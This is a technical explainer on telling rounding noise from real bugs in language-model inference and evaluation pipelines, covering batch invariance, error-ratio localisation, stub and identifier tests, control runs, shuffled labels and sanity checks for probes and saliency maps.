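Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured these differences for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions. They recorded the logits for the first token of each answer and changed one setting at a time. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 covers a wider range of numbers and keeps fewer digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times larger than FP16's. The "largest logit change" in the table is the biggest change among the model's 152,064 logits for a prompt, averaged over the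 prompts.

| What changed | Mean largest logit change | 95th percentile | Prompts with a different top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention routine, in 32-bit | 0.00006 | 0.00009 | 0 of 500 |
| 32-bit to FP16 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 3 of 500 |
| 32-bit to BF16 | 0.257 | 0.392 | 9 of 500 |
| Batch size from 1 to 50, in BF16 | 0.278 | 0.406 | 5 of 500 |
| BF16 to 8-bit weights | 0.991 | 1.500 | 18 of 500 |
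| Attention routine, in BF16 | 2.082 | 4.727 | 40 of 500 |

Changing vLLM's batch size from 1 to 50 moved the logits by 0.28 on average and changed the top token on 1.0% of prompts. Switching from 32-bit numbers to BF16 had about the same effect. The difference in the last row also comes from rounding, because the plainer attention routine rounds an intermediate result to BF16 while the faster one keeps it in 32 bits. No single tolerance suits every set-up, since a difference of 2.0 would be normal in one and alarming in another. These prompts had at most 78 tokens, and longer ones may behave differently.

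Rounding can change the top token only if it shifts at least one logit by half the gap between the two highest logits or more. For example, if those logits are 20.0 and 19.5, shifts of 0.28 in opposite directions could make them 19.72 and 19.78, which would change the top token. Shifts of that size could not do so with a gap of 2.31, the median in this experiment. When Wu and Xu compared FP16 and BF16 runs that used the faster attention routines with a 32-bit run, every changed top token was on one of the 39 prompts with a gap below 0.25. A changed top token is therefore much stronger evidence of a bug when the gap is large than when it is small.

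The effect on a benchmark score is small. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU at eight batch sizes from 1 to 128. The coefficient of variation in accuracy (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.61%, which is a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points at the model's accuracy of about 67%. The paper doesn't give the number format for this comparison.

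Nearly all the MMLU accuracy differences in the paper are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the runs used 285 questions, not the full set of about 14,000. If so, a difference of 0.4 points is little more than one question. On the full set, the same difference would be harder to explain by rounding, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would cancel more evenly.

### Telling rounding from a bug

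The simplest way to distinguish rounding from a bug is to raise the precision. Rounding errors in 64-bit numbers are about 35 trillion times smaller than in BF16, so a rounding difference of 0.28 would shrink to about $10^{-14}$, while a wrong index or a leak between examples would have about the same effect as before. The table shows a smaller version of this drop with 32-bit numbers, where switching attention routines changes the logits by only 0.00006, compared with 2.08 in BF16.

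A programmer can therefore run the batch-of-one test on a small model in 64-bit with a tolerance such as $10^{-9}$. The change of 0.0000025 in DistilBERT's logits, which was below torchtest2's tolerance, is 2,500 times this tolerance. Some models convert values to 32 bits inside certain layers regardless of the overall setting, so the tolerance may have to be looser unless the programmer removes the conversion.

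Many fast attention routines accept only 16-bit numbers, so a 64-bit run uses a different routine and can't reveal bugs in the fast one. It also skips any quantisation with a shared scale, so it misses the effects of that too. The programmer therefore also needs a test at the precision the evaluation uses, with a tolerance that reflects normal rounding at that precision.

A safe way to set that tolerance is to run each example alone twice, once in 32-bit and once in the evaluation's format. Neither run has neighbours or padding, so batching can't cause the difference between them. Setting the tolerance from the differences between batched and single runs is risky, because a bug would enlarge those differences and so loosen the tolerance. In Wu and Xu's experiment, vLLM's single BF16 runs differed from the 32-bit reference by 0.26 on average and 0.85 at most. A tolerance of about 1 would have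 been reasonable for that model and those prompts.

The test should compare logits before it compares text, because one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then in batches of varying size. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched after it. Two answers that look completely different may therefore come from a single near-tie between two tokens. Matching text can also hide a large change in logits. In the Llama 3.2 log, the chosen letter for one prompt stayed the same although its logits had changed by more than 16.

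Logits are more suitable than probabilities for this comparison because a probability's sensitivity to small numerical changes depends on its value. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities for four models at batch sizes from 2 to 16. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, with similar results for every model and processor they tried. This follows from the softmax function, under which a small change $\delta$ in the logit of a token with probability $p$ changes that probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.28$, the change is 0.07 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.003 when $p$ is 0.99. A test on probabilities could therefore miss a large error in the logits of a confident prediction.

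Both runs must also receive the same tokens. Llama 3.1's standard prompt format inserts the current date, so a single run on Monday and a batched run on Tuesday have different prompts. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, changing the date (coefficient of variation 0.78%) affected accuracy slightly more than changing the batch size did. Saving the token IDs from one run and reusing them in the other keeps the prompts identical.

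Once the inputs match, the pattern of the differences can help show whether they are only rounding. Rounding tends to produce changes of a similar size across examples and lengths. In the BF16 batch comparison, the 95th percentile was only 1.5 times the mean. A value far above the others is worth investigating, as with the Gemma 4 prompt whose logits moved by about 0.5 for most padded lengths but by 40 for one. Such a jump doesn't rule out rounding, because the plainer attention routine in BF16 moved one prompt's logits by 14 when the average was 2.

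A better check keeps the shape fixed. Gond and colleagues explain that most kernels add numbers in the same order for every input of a given shape. When a substitution test uses replacements of the same length, the other outputs should therefore normally be identical to the last bit. The tolerance is then zero, even in BF16 and with ordinary kernels. The comparison run can also fill the batch with copies of the example being tested, which removes all other content without changing the shape.

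This check has exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neighbours' words can change how many tokens each expert receives, so shapes inside the model may vary even when the batch's shape doesn't. Rounding can depend on the neighbours in other kinds of model too, as torchtest2's false alarm for LowFormer showed. Moving the example to another slot is less reliable than replacing its neighbours, because some matrix routines add numbers in different orders for different parts of the output, as does one common way of summing results from several processors. A small difference at a fixed shape is therefore a reason to repeat the test in 64-bit precision, where rounding differences would almost vanish.

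### Exact tests with batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each example's values in the same order at every batch size. It might always give a whole row to one core, or always split the sum into pieces of the same length. If every kernel in the model works this way, a batched run and a single run should match bit for bit, and the programmer no longer has to choose a tolerance.

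LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, another program for serving language models. Besides replacing kernels, the developers had to change how SGLang divides long prompts. If two prompts have 6,000 tokens each and the program processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, it normally takes all of the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so the first prompt's length determines where it cuts the second. The new mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so the other prompt's length no longer affects the order of addition.

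LMSYS tested the new mode on Qwen3-8B by running the same prompts 50 times in different batches and counting the distinct outputs. With one of the attention routines, the normal mode gave four different outputs for a single prompt as the batch size varied, and up to 18 in a harder test that mixed prompts of different lengths cut from one long text. The new mode gave one output in every case. At the time, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models.

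Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up ways of keeping all the cores busy. In Gond and colleagues' measurements, batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard routine. They also ran 11 requests at once in SGLang. When one request needed an exactly repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, from 931 tokens per second to about 415. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of its three attention routines, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. It recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. For a test on a few dozen examples, these slowdowns add little time.

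*LLM-42* presents a lower-overhead method that relies on fixed shapes. The program generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a recomputed token differs, the program goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

Even exact agreement doesn't rule out an error that affects both runs.

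### Ekka: finding where an error starts

A programmer can catch an error that is present in every run by comparing the program with a different one that should give the same results. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison for programs that serve language models. They first studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. In 43.8% of the reports, the benchmark score fell but the text still looked normal. Other errors caused nonsense or endless repetition, different results for the same input, or badly formatted output that other programs couldn't read.

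| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic of the serving program | 30.6% |
| Code for a particular model | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% |

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so some errors probably had more than one cause. As the last row shows, a difference can consist entirely of rounding and still be an error worth fixing, which matters when setting a tolerance. In one case, vLLM summed a long series of numbers in BF16, and the rounding errors accumulated until the results no longer matched those of Hugging Face's library.

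A batch-of-one test would probably have missed a vLLM error that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage. Gemma 3 uses a sliding window in only some of its layers, but vLLM applied the window to every layer, whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch. The text still looked plausible. Asked for the total cost of a food order, the model correctly worked out three amounts of $15, $3 and $2, then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and answered $100. With Hugging Face's library, it correctly answered $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding the cause.

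To separate errors like this from rounding, Ekka compares three versions of each component's output. $X_T$ comes from the program under test (the target) in low precision, $X_R$ from a trusted program (the reference) in low precision, and $Y_R$ from the trusted program in full precision. The error ratio is

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert_2}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert_2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures how much rounding moves the trusted program's output. The numerator measures how far the tested program is from the same full-precision result. The values below are invented.

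| Output | Values | Distance from full precision | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, full precision | 1.000, 2.000 | 0 | |
| Reference, low precision | 1.003, 1.996 | 0.005 | |
| Target, correct | 0.996, 2.003 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Target, faulty | 1.030, 1.960 | 0.050 | 10 |

A fixed limit on the distance would not work for every component. If another component's outputs were in the thousands, rounding alone might move them by 5, a hundred times the error in the faulty row here, but the ratio would still be about 1.

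Gu and colleagues treat a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. For three models without known bugs, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the 99th percentile was at most 1.41. In nine real bugs, the ratio at the faulty component ranged from 3.13 to 1,093.75, and for the Gemma 3 error it was 17. The ratio also detects excessive rounding. In another model, ERNIE 4.5, a component that ran in the wrong number format had a ratio of 9.47.

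Ekka looks for the first component from which the ratio stays high, because a faulty component passes its error on to later ones. Suppose the ratios, in the order the components run, are 0.9, 1.0, 8.0, 1.1, 0.9, 17.0, 9.0, 12.0 and 11.0. The third is high, but the next two are normal, so Ekka has probably compared the wrong arrays there. The ratios stay high from the sixth onwards, so the sixth component is the most likely to be faulty.

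Comparing the right arrays is difficult because the two programs organise the same model differently. For example, vLLM computes three arrays in one step, while Hugging Face's library computes them separately. Ekka uses a language model to match the components and write code that puts their outputs in the same layout. It then checks that the shapes match, but this check can't detect values in the wrong order. Ekka's success rate on the nine bugs fell from 84% to 39% without the examples and tools that help with this step.

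The full test covered 17 real bugs. Ekka listed three suspected components each time, and the faulty one was among them in 80% of single attempts. The success rate rose to 88% when a bug counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the nine-bug subset, Ekka succeeded in 84% of single attempts, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also traced four unresolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four. In one, vLLM had left out the marker that should start each text for Gemma 3.

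These results provide little evidence about errors in batching itself. Ekka focuses on the model's code and kernels, so it isn't designed for the largest group of causes in the study, the logic of the serving program. The 17 bugs include only 12 of the 36 suitable ones from the study. Most of the others needed unavailable hardware or very large models, but four needed older software, very specific text lengths, or very specific combinations of simultaneous requests. Many batching bugs appear only with such lengths or combinations.

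The same ratio could still help to locate a batching bug. The batched run would be the target, a single run of the same program would be the reference, and a single 32-bit run would provide the full-precision values. Nobody would have to match components between two programs, but the code would have to remove the padding before comparing activations. Wu and Xu's figures suggest that a correct program would give a ratio of about 1. The mean largest logit difference from the 32-bit run was 0.2644 for vLLM in batches of 50 and 0.2636 for single prompts, a ratio of 1.00. If the ratio stays high from some layer onwards, the batching error probably enters there. If it is near 1 throughout the model but the saved results still differ, the error is in the code that handles the outputs.

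## How do synthetic inputs and control runs expose these errors?

Invariance tests compare two runs of the same code, so they miss any error that both runs share, such as labels that the code shuffles with a fixed seed. To catch such an error, a programmer needs a run whose correct result they know in advance. They can write each example's identity into its input, so that every output shows which example it came from, or they can choose a model and labels for which they can calculate the correct score with simple arithmetic.

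### Writing each example's identity into its input

A programmer can check the code around a model by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return the input unchanged. The code that loads, pads and batches the examples and saves the results stays the same as in the real evaluation.

Suppose the test has seven examples with 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, 2 and 4 tokens, and the code runs them in batches of three. Each token is a two-digit number, the example's number followed by the token's position in the text, so example 4 consists of 41, 42 and 43. Padding tokens are 0. The stub returns the token it receives at each position, and the pipeline picks the output at the last real token, as it would with logits. The table shows what the seven records contain when the code is correct and when it has various bugs.

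| What the code does | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 14 | 22 | 35 | 43 | 56 | 62 | 74 |
| Drops the incomplete last batch | 14 | 22 | 35 | 43 | 56 | 62 | none |
| Fills the last batch with examples 1 and 2 | 14, 14 | 22, 22 | 35 | 43 | 56 | 62 | 74 |
| Shifts outputs by one within each batch | 22 | 35 | 14 | 56 | 62 | 43 | 74 |
| Loses output 2 but keeps its label | 14 | 35 | 43 | 56 | 62 | 74 | none |
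| Uses the position in the batch as the position in the dataset | 74 | 56 | 62 | none | none | none | none |
| Reads position $L-1$ with left padding | 13 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 74 |

The shift within each batch leaves example 7 with the right output, because it is alone in its batch. Every identifier still appears exactly once, so counting them wouldn't reveal the error. The test also has to compare each record with the output that belongs there:

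```
saved = pipeline(examples, model=stub, batch_size=3)
assert sorted(r.id for r in saved) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]
for r in saved:
    assert r.output == last_token[r.id]
```

The check on the sorted identifiers catches missing and repeated records, even if the code drops one example and repeats another so that the total is still seven. `r.id` has to come from the metadata the pipeline saved, because an identifier worked out from the output would always agree with that output.

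A stub that answers instantly may return everything in order when a real server wouldn't. Delaying early requests more than late ones tests code that collects answers as they arrive, and making one request fail shows how the code handles a missing answer. To test code that saves activations, the stub can fill each activation with its example and token indices.

The identifiers also have to be unique. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models repair the programs they write, reports that its code labelled records with only the task's name. Several models had worked on the same tasks, so the code merged their records and produced 202 rows for 290 units. A critical review of the code found the bug, but comparing the row count with the expected count would have been enough to detect it.

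### Extreme values and missing-value markers

The stub replaces the model, so it can't show whether the model itself mixes examples. To test that, the programmer runs the real model and gives one example a value so unusual that any effect on the others is easy to see.

A very large number works well for detecting statistics that cover the whole batch. If a layer uses one 8-bit quantisation scale for a batch of values between 0 and 1, changing one value to 1,000 raises the scale from 1/255 to 1000/255, or about 3.9, and the code rounds all the other values to 0. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) lists extremely large inputs and all-zero inputs among 21 relations for testing machine-learning programs.

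The extreme value shouldn't be too large. In one common 16-bit format, values above 65,504 become infinity, which can cause other errors. Many models also rescale each token's values before each layer, which shrinks the extreme value, so the programmer may have to use a hook to insert it just before the layer under test.

NaN also makes a good marker, because almost any calculation that includes it gives NaN. If the code subtracts the batch mean from the three film reviews' scores and one score is NaN, the mean and all three results are NaN. In *NaN-Propagation*, Sharpe (2025) took a program that calculates the weight of an aircraft wing, replaced its 38 inputs with NaN one at a time, and recorded which of the 37 outputs became NaN. This revealed dozens of connections between inputs and outputs that the usual method had missed.

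The usual way to test whether an output depends on an input is to change the input slightly and see whether the output changes. Both this test and a gradient test can miss a dependence where the slope is zero, as with $x^2$ at $x = 0$. Replacing the input with NaN reveals the dependence in this case, because the square of NaN is NaN.

NaN can also cause false alarms, particularly with attention masks. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 to three tokens with values 2, 3 and $v$, because the mask hides the last one. The result is

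$$0.4 \cdot 2 + 0.6 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot v,$$

which is 2.6 for any ordinary number $v$. But zero times NaN is NaN, so if $v$ is NaN, the result is NaN too, even though the mask works. In a packed row, this would look like a leak between examples. Repeating the test with two different ordinary numbers in place of NaN settles the question, because a correctly masked token leaves the result at 2.6 both times. Sharpe gives $x - x$ as another false alarm, since it is always 0 for ordinary numbers but NaN for NaN. Some older libraries also fill a whole list of results with NaN when only one of them should be affected.

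The marker misses a connection if the code removes NaN along the way. Some functions replace it with zero, and others skip it when they compute an average. In NumPy, a common numerical library, `maximum` and `fmax` both return the larger of two numbers, but given 0 and NaN, `maximum` returns NaN and `fmax` returns 0. A NaN test also covers only the code that runs during the test. In Sharpe's example, some connections exist only if the wing has a supporting strut. The programmer should therefore confirm that the marked example's own output becomes NaN. If it doesn't, normal outputs for the other examples don't show that the code keeps the examples separate. In a language model, the programmer has to insert the marker at the embeddings, as in the gradient test.

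Sharpe also proposes numbering the markers. A 32-bit NaN has room for about four million tags, so a programmer could mark every example in a batch and trace them all in one run. But when an operation combines two tagged values, the result usually keeps only one tag, which hides the influence of the other value. The method also requires hardware that preserves the tags, which many graphics processors don't do.

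A marker would probably spread between examples in some programs that detect unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) found that three of the detectors it examined normalise each graph's score over all the graphs in its test batch. Two of the three, SIGNET and CVTGAD, had the highest scores of the benchmark's 12 detectors. The default batch size of 9,999 puts the whole test set in one batch, so each graph's score depends on which other graphs are in the test set.

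### Control runs with a predicted score

Tracing shows where values go, while a control run also tests the scoring. Suppose the seven examples have alternating labels, starting with positive, so four are positive and three are negative.

| Control | Predicted accuracy | For the seven examples | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub that knows the answers | 100% | 100% | outputs paired with the wrong labels | dropped or repeated examples |
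| Always answer "positive" | share of positive labels | 57% | dropped, repeated or misweighted examples | outputs paired with the wrong labels |
| Perfect model, shuffled labels | $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the positive share | 51% on average | code that picks the best of many scores | outputs paired with the wrong labels |
| Real model without its input | about the best constant answer or less | about 57% or less | answers that are visible elsewhere in the prompt | outputs paired with the wrong labels |

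A stub built to return the correct answers must read each one from the example's input. If it looks them up in the list that the scorer uses, it will score 100% even when that list is in the wrong order. When the stub reads from the input, a score near chance suggests that the code has shuffled the pairing of outputs and labels, and a score of 0% suggests reversed labels.

A stub that is always right still scores 100% when the code drops examples, so it helps to make the stub wrong on purpose. If it fails only on the last of seven examples, run in batches of three, the accuracy should be 6/7, or 86%. Code that drops the incomplete last batch reports 100%, and code that averages the accuracies of the three batches reports 67%.

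For an AI agent, which acts over many steps, a recorded successful run can replace the stub. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests such as refunds, and its scorer checks the final state of a database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test that replayed a successful run through this scorer, without running a model, and got a score of 1.0. Changing one database entry lowered the score to 0.0, as it should.

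A control run that gives the same answer for every example catches errors in weighting. If the seven examples are split into batches of three, three and one, "positive" is correct for two in the first batch, one in the second and the only example in the third. Averaging the three batch accuracies gives 67%, but the true accuracy is four out of seven, or 57%. The equivalent in ranking tasks is to give every candidate the same score, which would have exposed the tie-breaking error that Sun and colleagues found.

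The equivalent for an agent is to do nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks. In some tasks the right response is to refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer treats a refusal and no response the same because neither changes the database. *The Double Measurement Confound* reports a similar figure for retail, 5 of 115 tasks. In a more blatant case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent read a book chapter but never wrote the summary the task asked for, and the scoring program gave it a perfect score although its own check had marked the submission as invalid.

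In the control without input, the programmer removes the image, document or question that the model needs and keeps the rest of the prompt. A score higher than the best constant answer would get may mean that the remaining text contains the answer or makes it easy to guess. If removing the input changes nothing, the input may never have reached the model.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) ran this control on models that take images and text, then checked that it had worked. The models' replies mentioned that there was no image, and accuracy in the perception categories fell towards the level achievable from the answer options alone. A different bug, in the audit's own code, filled gaps in the models' answers with the official answers, which reduced the number of questions with "unanimous conflicts" from 134 to 12. A stub that returned nothing would probably have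 exposed this bug, because the code would have filled its blanks with official answers and scored it far above zero.

A control can reveal an error that repeating the experiment does not. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents software that helps research groups search and summarise papers, describes a test of whether an agent's claims matched the passages it had read. The code that recorded the passages used an outdated list of search tools, so the judge received only a fraction of them. The measured difference between the agent and the comparison system was close to zero, at 0.010 to 0.023, and was similar with two language models and in three runs. A control in which the agent copied sentences from passages it had read should have scored high, so a low score would have pointed to the missing passages.

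Some controls should change nothing, as when a researcher patches an activation with itself. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) recommends choosing "a control that a change must not move" when comparing two versions of a model. Its first comparison had shown an accuracy gain and two large losses, none of them real. One hazard it lists is a single random generator that chose each task's validation examples and was also used for every other random step in the file. Adding a random step anywhere can then change which examples end up in the validation set. The fix was to seed each choice with the task's name.

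### What shuffled labels can and can't show

Shuffling the labels destroys any real connection between outputs and answers, so the score should fall to chance. If the pairing is already broken, the score is at chance both before and after the shuffle, so the control passes despite the error.

Lu and Yan found such a bug in their audit of the UB-GOLD benchmark. For five kinds of detector, the code went through the test set once to collect scores and again, in a different shuffled order, to collect labels. The benchmark measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal graph, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. One detector, WL-IF, averaged 49.83 with the released code. Shuffling the labels again would still have given about 50, so it would not have revealed the error. A stub that returned the true labels as scores would have revealed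 it by getting about 50 instead of 100.

On the DD dataset, WL-IF scored 48.20 with the released code. With the pairs corrected and settings chosen using the test labels, it scored 65.04. The published score of 70.49 is far too high to have come from the released code, and Lu and Yan couldn't find its source.

When shuffled labels give a score above chance, some step in the pipeline is probably using them to make a choice. UB-GOLD's code tests a detector repeatedly during training and keeps the version with the highest test score. When Lu and Yan shuffled the labels and selected a version in the same way, it scored on average 3.80 points higher than the final version. This kind of selection can also hide a pairing error. When they replayed the mispaired evaluation for a detector called InfoGraph, the selected scores were between 56 and 67, which look like the results of a weak but working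 detector.

Scores can also fall below chance. Suppose a dataset has ten positive and ten negative examples, and the code tests each one after training on the other 19. Leaving out a positive example leaves nine positives and ten negatives, so a model that predicts the more common label wrongly answers "negative". Leaving out a negative example causes the opposite error, so the accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs that language models write from scientific theories, one of four analyses averaged 0.436 with shuffled labels, where 0.5 is chance. Individual shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.063, so a single score of 0.436 would be unremarkable, but an average varies much less. Over 20 independent shuffles, for example, its standard error would be $0.063/\sqrt{20} = 0.014$, and 0.436 would be more than four standard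 errors below chance.

Scores from shuffled labels vary much more in some tests than in others. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled the labels 100 times in each of six tests of models trained on brain recordings. The average score in each test was between 0.49 and 0.52, but the spread of scores across shuffles ranged from 0.010 to 0.114. A single shuffle scoring 0.60 would be alarming in the test with the smallest spread but ordinary in the one with the largest. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from another dementia scored 0.670 with the real labels, and its reported p-value was 0.099. The usual p-value is $(m+1)/101$, where $m$ is the number of the 100 shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, so nine shuffles did.

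The shuffle has to treat examples that belong together as a unit. In the dementia tests, each participant received one shuffled diagnosis for all of their recordings. Shuffling each recording separately would have produced many more independent labels and made the spread look too small.

The chance level isn't always one divided by the number of classes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one task has six possible answers, but some are more common at certain positions in a sequence. Guessing the most common answer at each position gives 17.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing uniformly at random, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 17.5% and 17.9%.

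### Scoring against shifted labels

An offset scan looks for a shift between outputs and labels by trying several. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the output in position $i$, $y_i$ is the label in that position, and $s$ gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the score at offset $k$ is

$$A(k) = \text{average of } s(\hat{y}_i,\, y_{i+k}) \text{ over all } i \text{ for which both exist}.$$

The scan computes this score for every $k$ from −3 to +3, using outputs the evaluation has already saved. If the pairing is correct, the score should be highest at $k = 0$. The table shows the expected scores for a model with 0.80 accuracy on 500 randomly ordered examples from four equally common classes.

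| Error | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each position holds the next example's output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same shift within batches of four | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output 300 lost, its label kept | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

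When the shift stays within batches of four, three outputs in each batch belong one place later and the fourth belongs three places earlier, so the scan has a second, smaller peak at −3. When the code loses output 300, the peak at 0 comes from the first 299 outputs and the peak at +1 from the rest. The highest score is still at 0, so the programmer has to look at the whole scan, not just its maximum. Scanning the two halves of the file separately would then help locate the break.

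Baggerly and Coombes did much the same by hand when they found the shift in the cisplatin gene list.

The scan works poorly on data sorted by class, where a shift barely changes the score, so the programmer should shuffle the examples and labels together first. The scan also needs a model that does better than chance. If the code has randomly scrambled which label goes with which example, as in UB-GOLD, every offset gives a score near chance, with no peak. A range of −3 to +3 is too narrow for some bugs. For example, a recording hook that saves one extra batch of 64 shifts everything by 64 places, so the programmer should also try multiples of the batch size.

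### Control tasks for probes

In interpretability research, a probe's accuracy needs a control too, because a probe can learn a task without using the information it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dull" got the tag for plural nouns, it was labelled a plural noun in every sentence. The activations can't contain these made-up tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

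The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags almost as well, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that the activations contain grammatical information. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

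A probe should score well above chance on these random tags, unlike on ordinary shuffled labels, because each word always has the same tag. If a pairing error attaches each activation to the wrong word, the probe can learn neither the real tags nor the random ones, and both accuracies fall towards the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. A low score on the control task is therefore a good sign only if the score on the real task is high.

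Later work has questioned how much selectivity shows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model itself as the probe and scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that random tags measure only what the probe can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations, and reports that this measure doesn't require the careful tuning that selectivity does.

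Researchers still use control tasks, but they adapt them to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can detect positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position remains as useful as it was with the real labels. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

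### Randomised models and saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a model's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained models on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right. These models had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should have differed from those of a normal model.

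When the model's weights were random, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as expected. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, although they looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Judging the maps by eye could also mislead. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had random weights, but the map's correlation with the original was about zero when the comparison took the sign of each value into account.

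The same control can catch a pipeline error. If randomizing the weights leaves every saved activation or map unchanged, the code may be loading an old file instead of running the randomized model.

A failed check doesn't always mean that the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random model's map may highlight it. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random model's. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these tasks.

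Passing the test with random weights doesn't prove that a map is good either, since maps of random noise easily score high on it (Binder et al., 2022, preprint). Binder et al. also noted that Guided Backpropagation does badly on this test but beats several gradient-based methods when researchers cover parts of an image and measure the effect on the prediction. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder et al. (2023) explain part of this gap. Parts of the network with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random, so a good map should change only partly. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. It is still used as a basic check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

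### Planting a bug on purpose

A check may pass because it is broken. For example, a loop that compares each saved record with its expected value passes if the list of records is empty. To test whether a check can fail, the programmer adds a bug on purpose, confirms that the check reports it, and then removes the bug.

With the seven examples, swapping the outputs of examples 5 and 6 lowers the known-answer stub's score from 100% to 71%, because example 5 is positive and example 6 is negative. Swapping the outputs of examples 4 and 6 leaves the score at 100%, because both are negative. The identifier stub detects both swaps. Testing only the first swap would have made the known-answer stub look more sensitive than it is.

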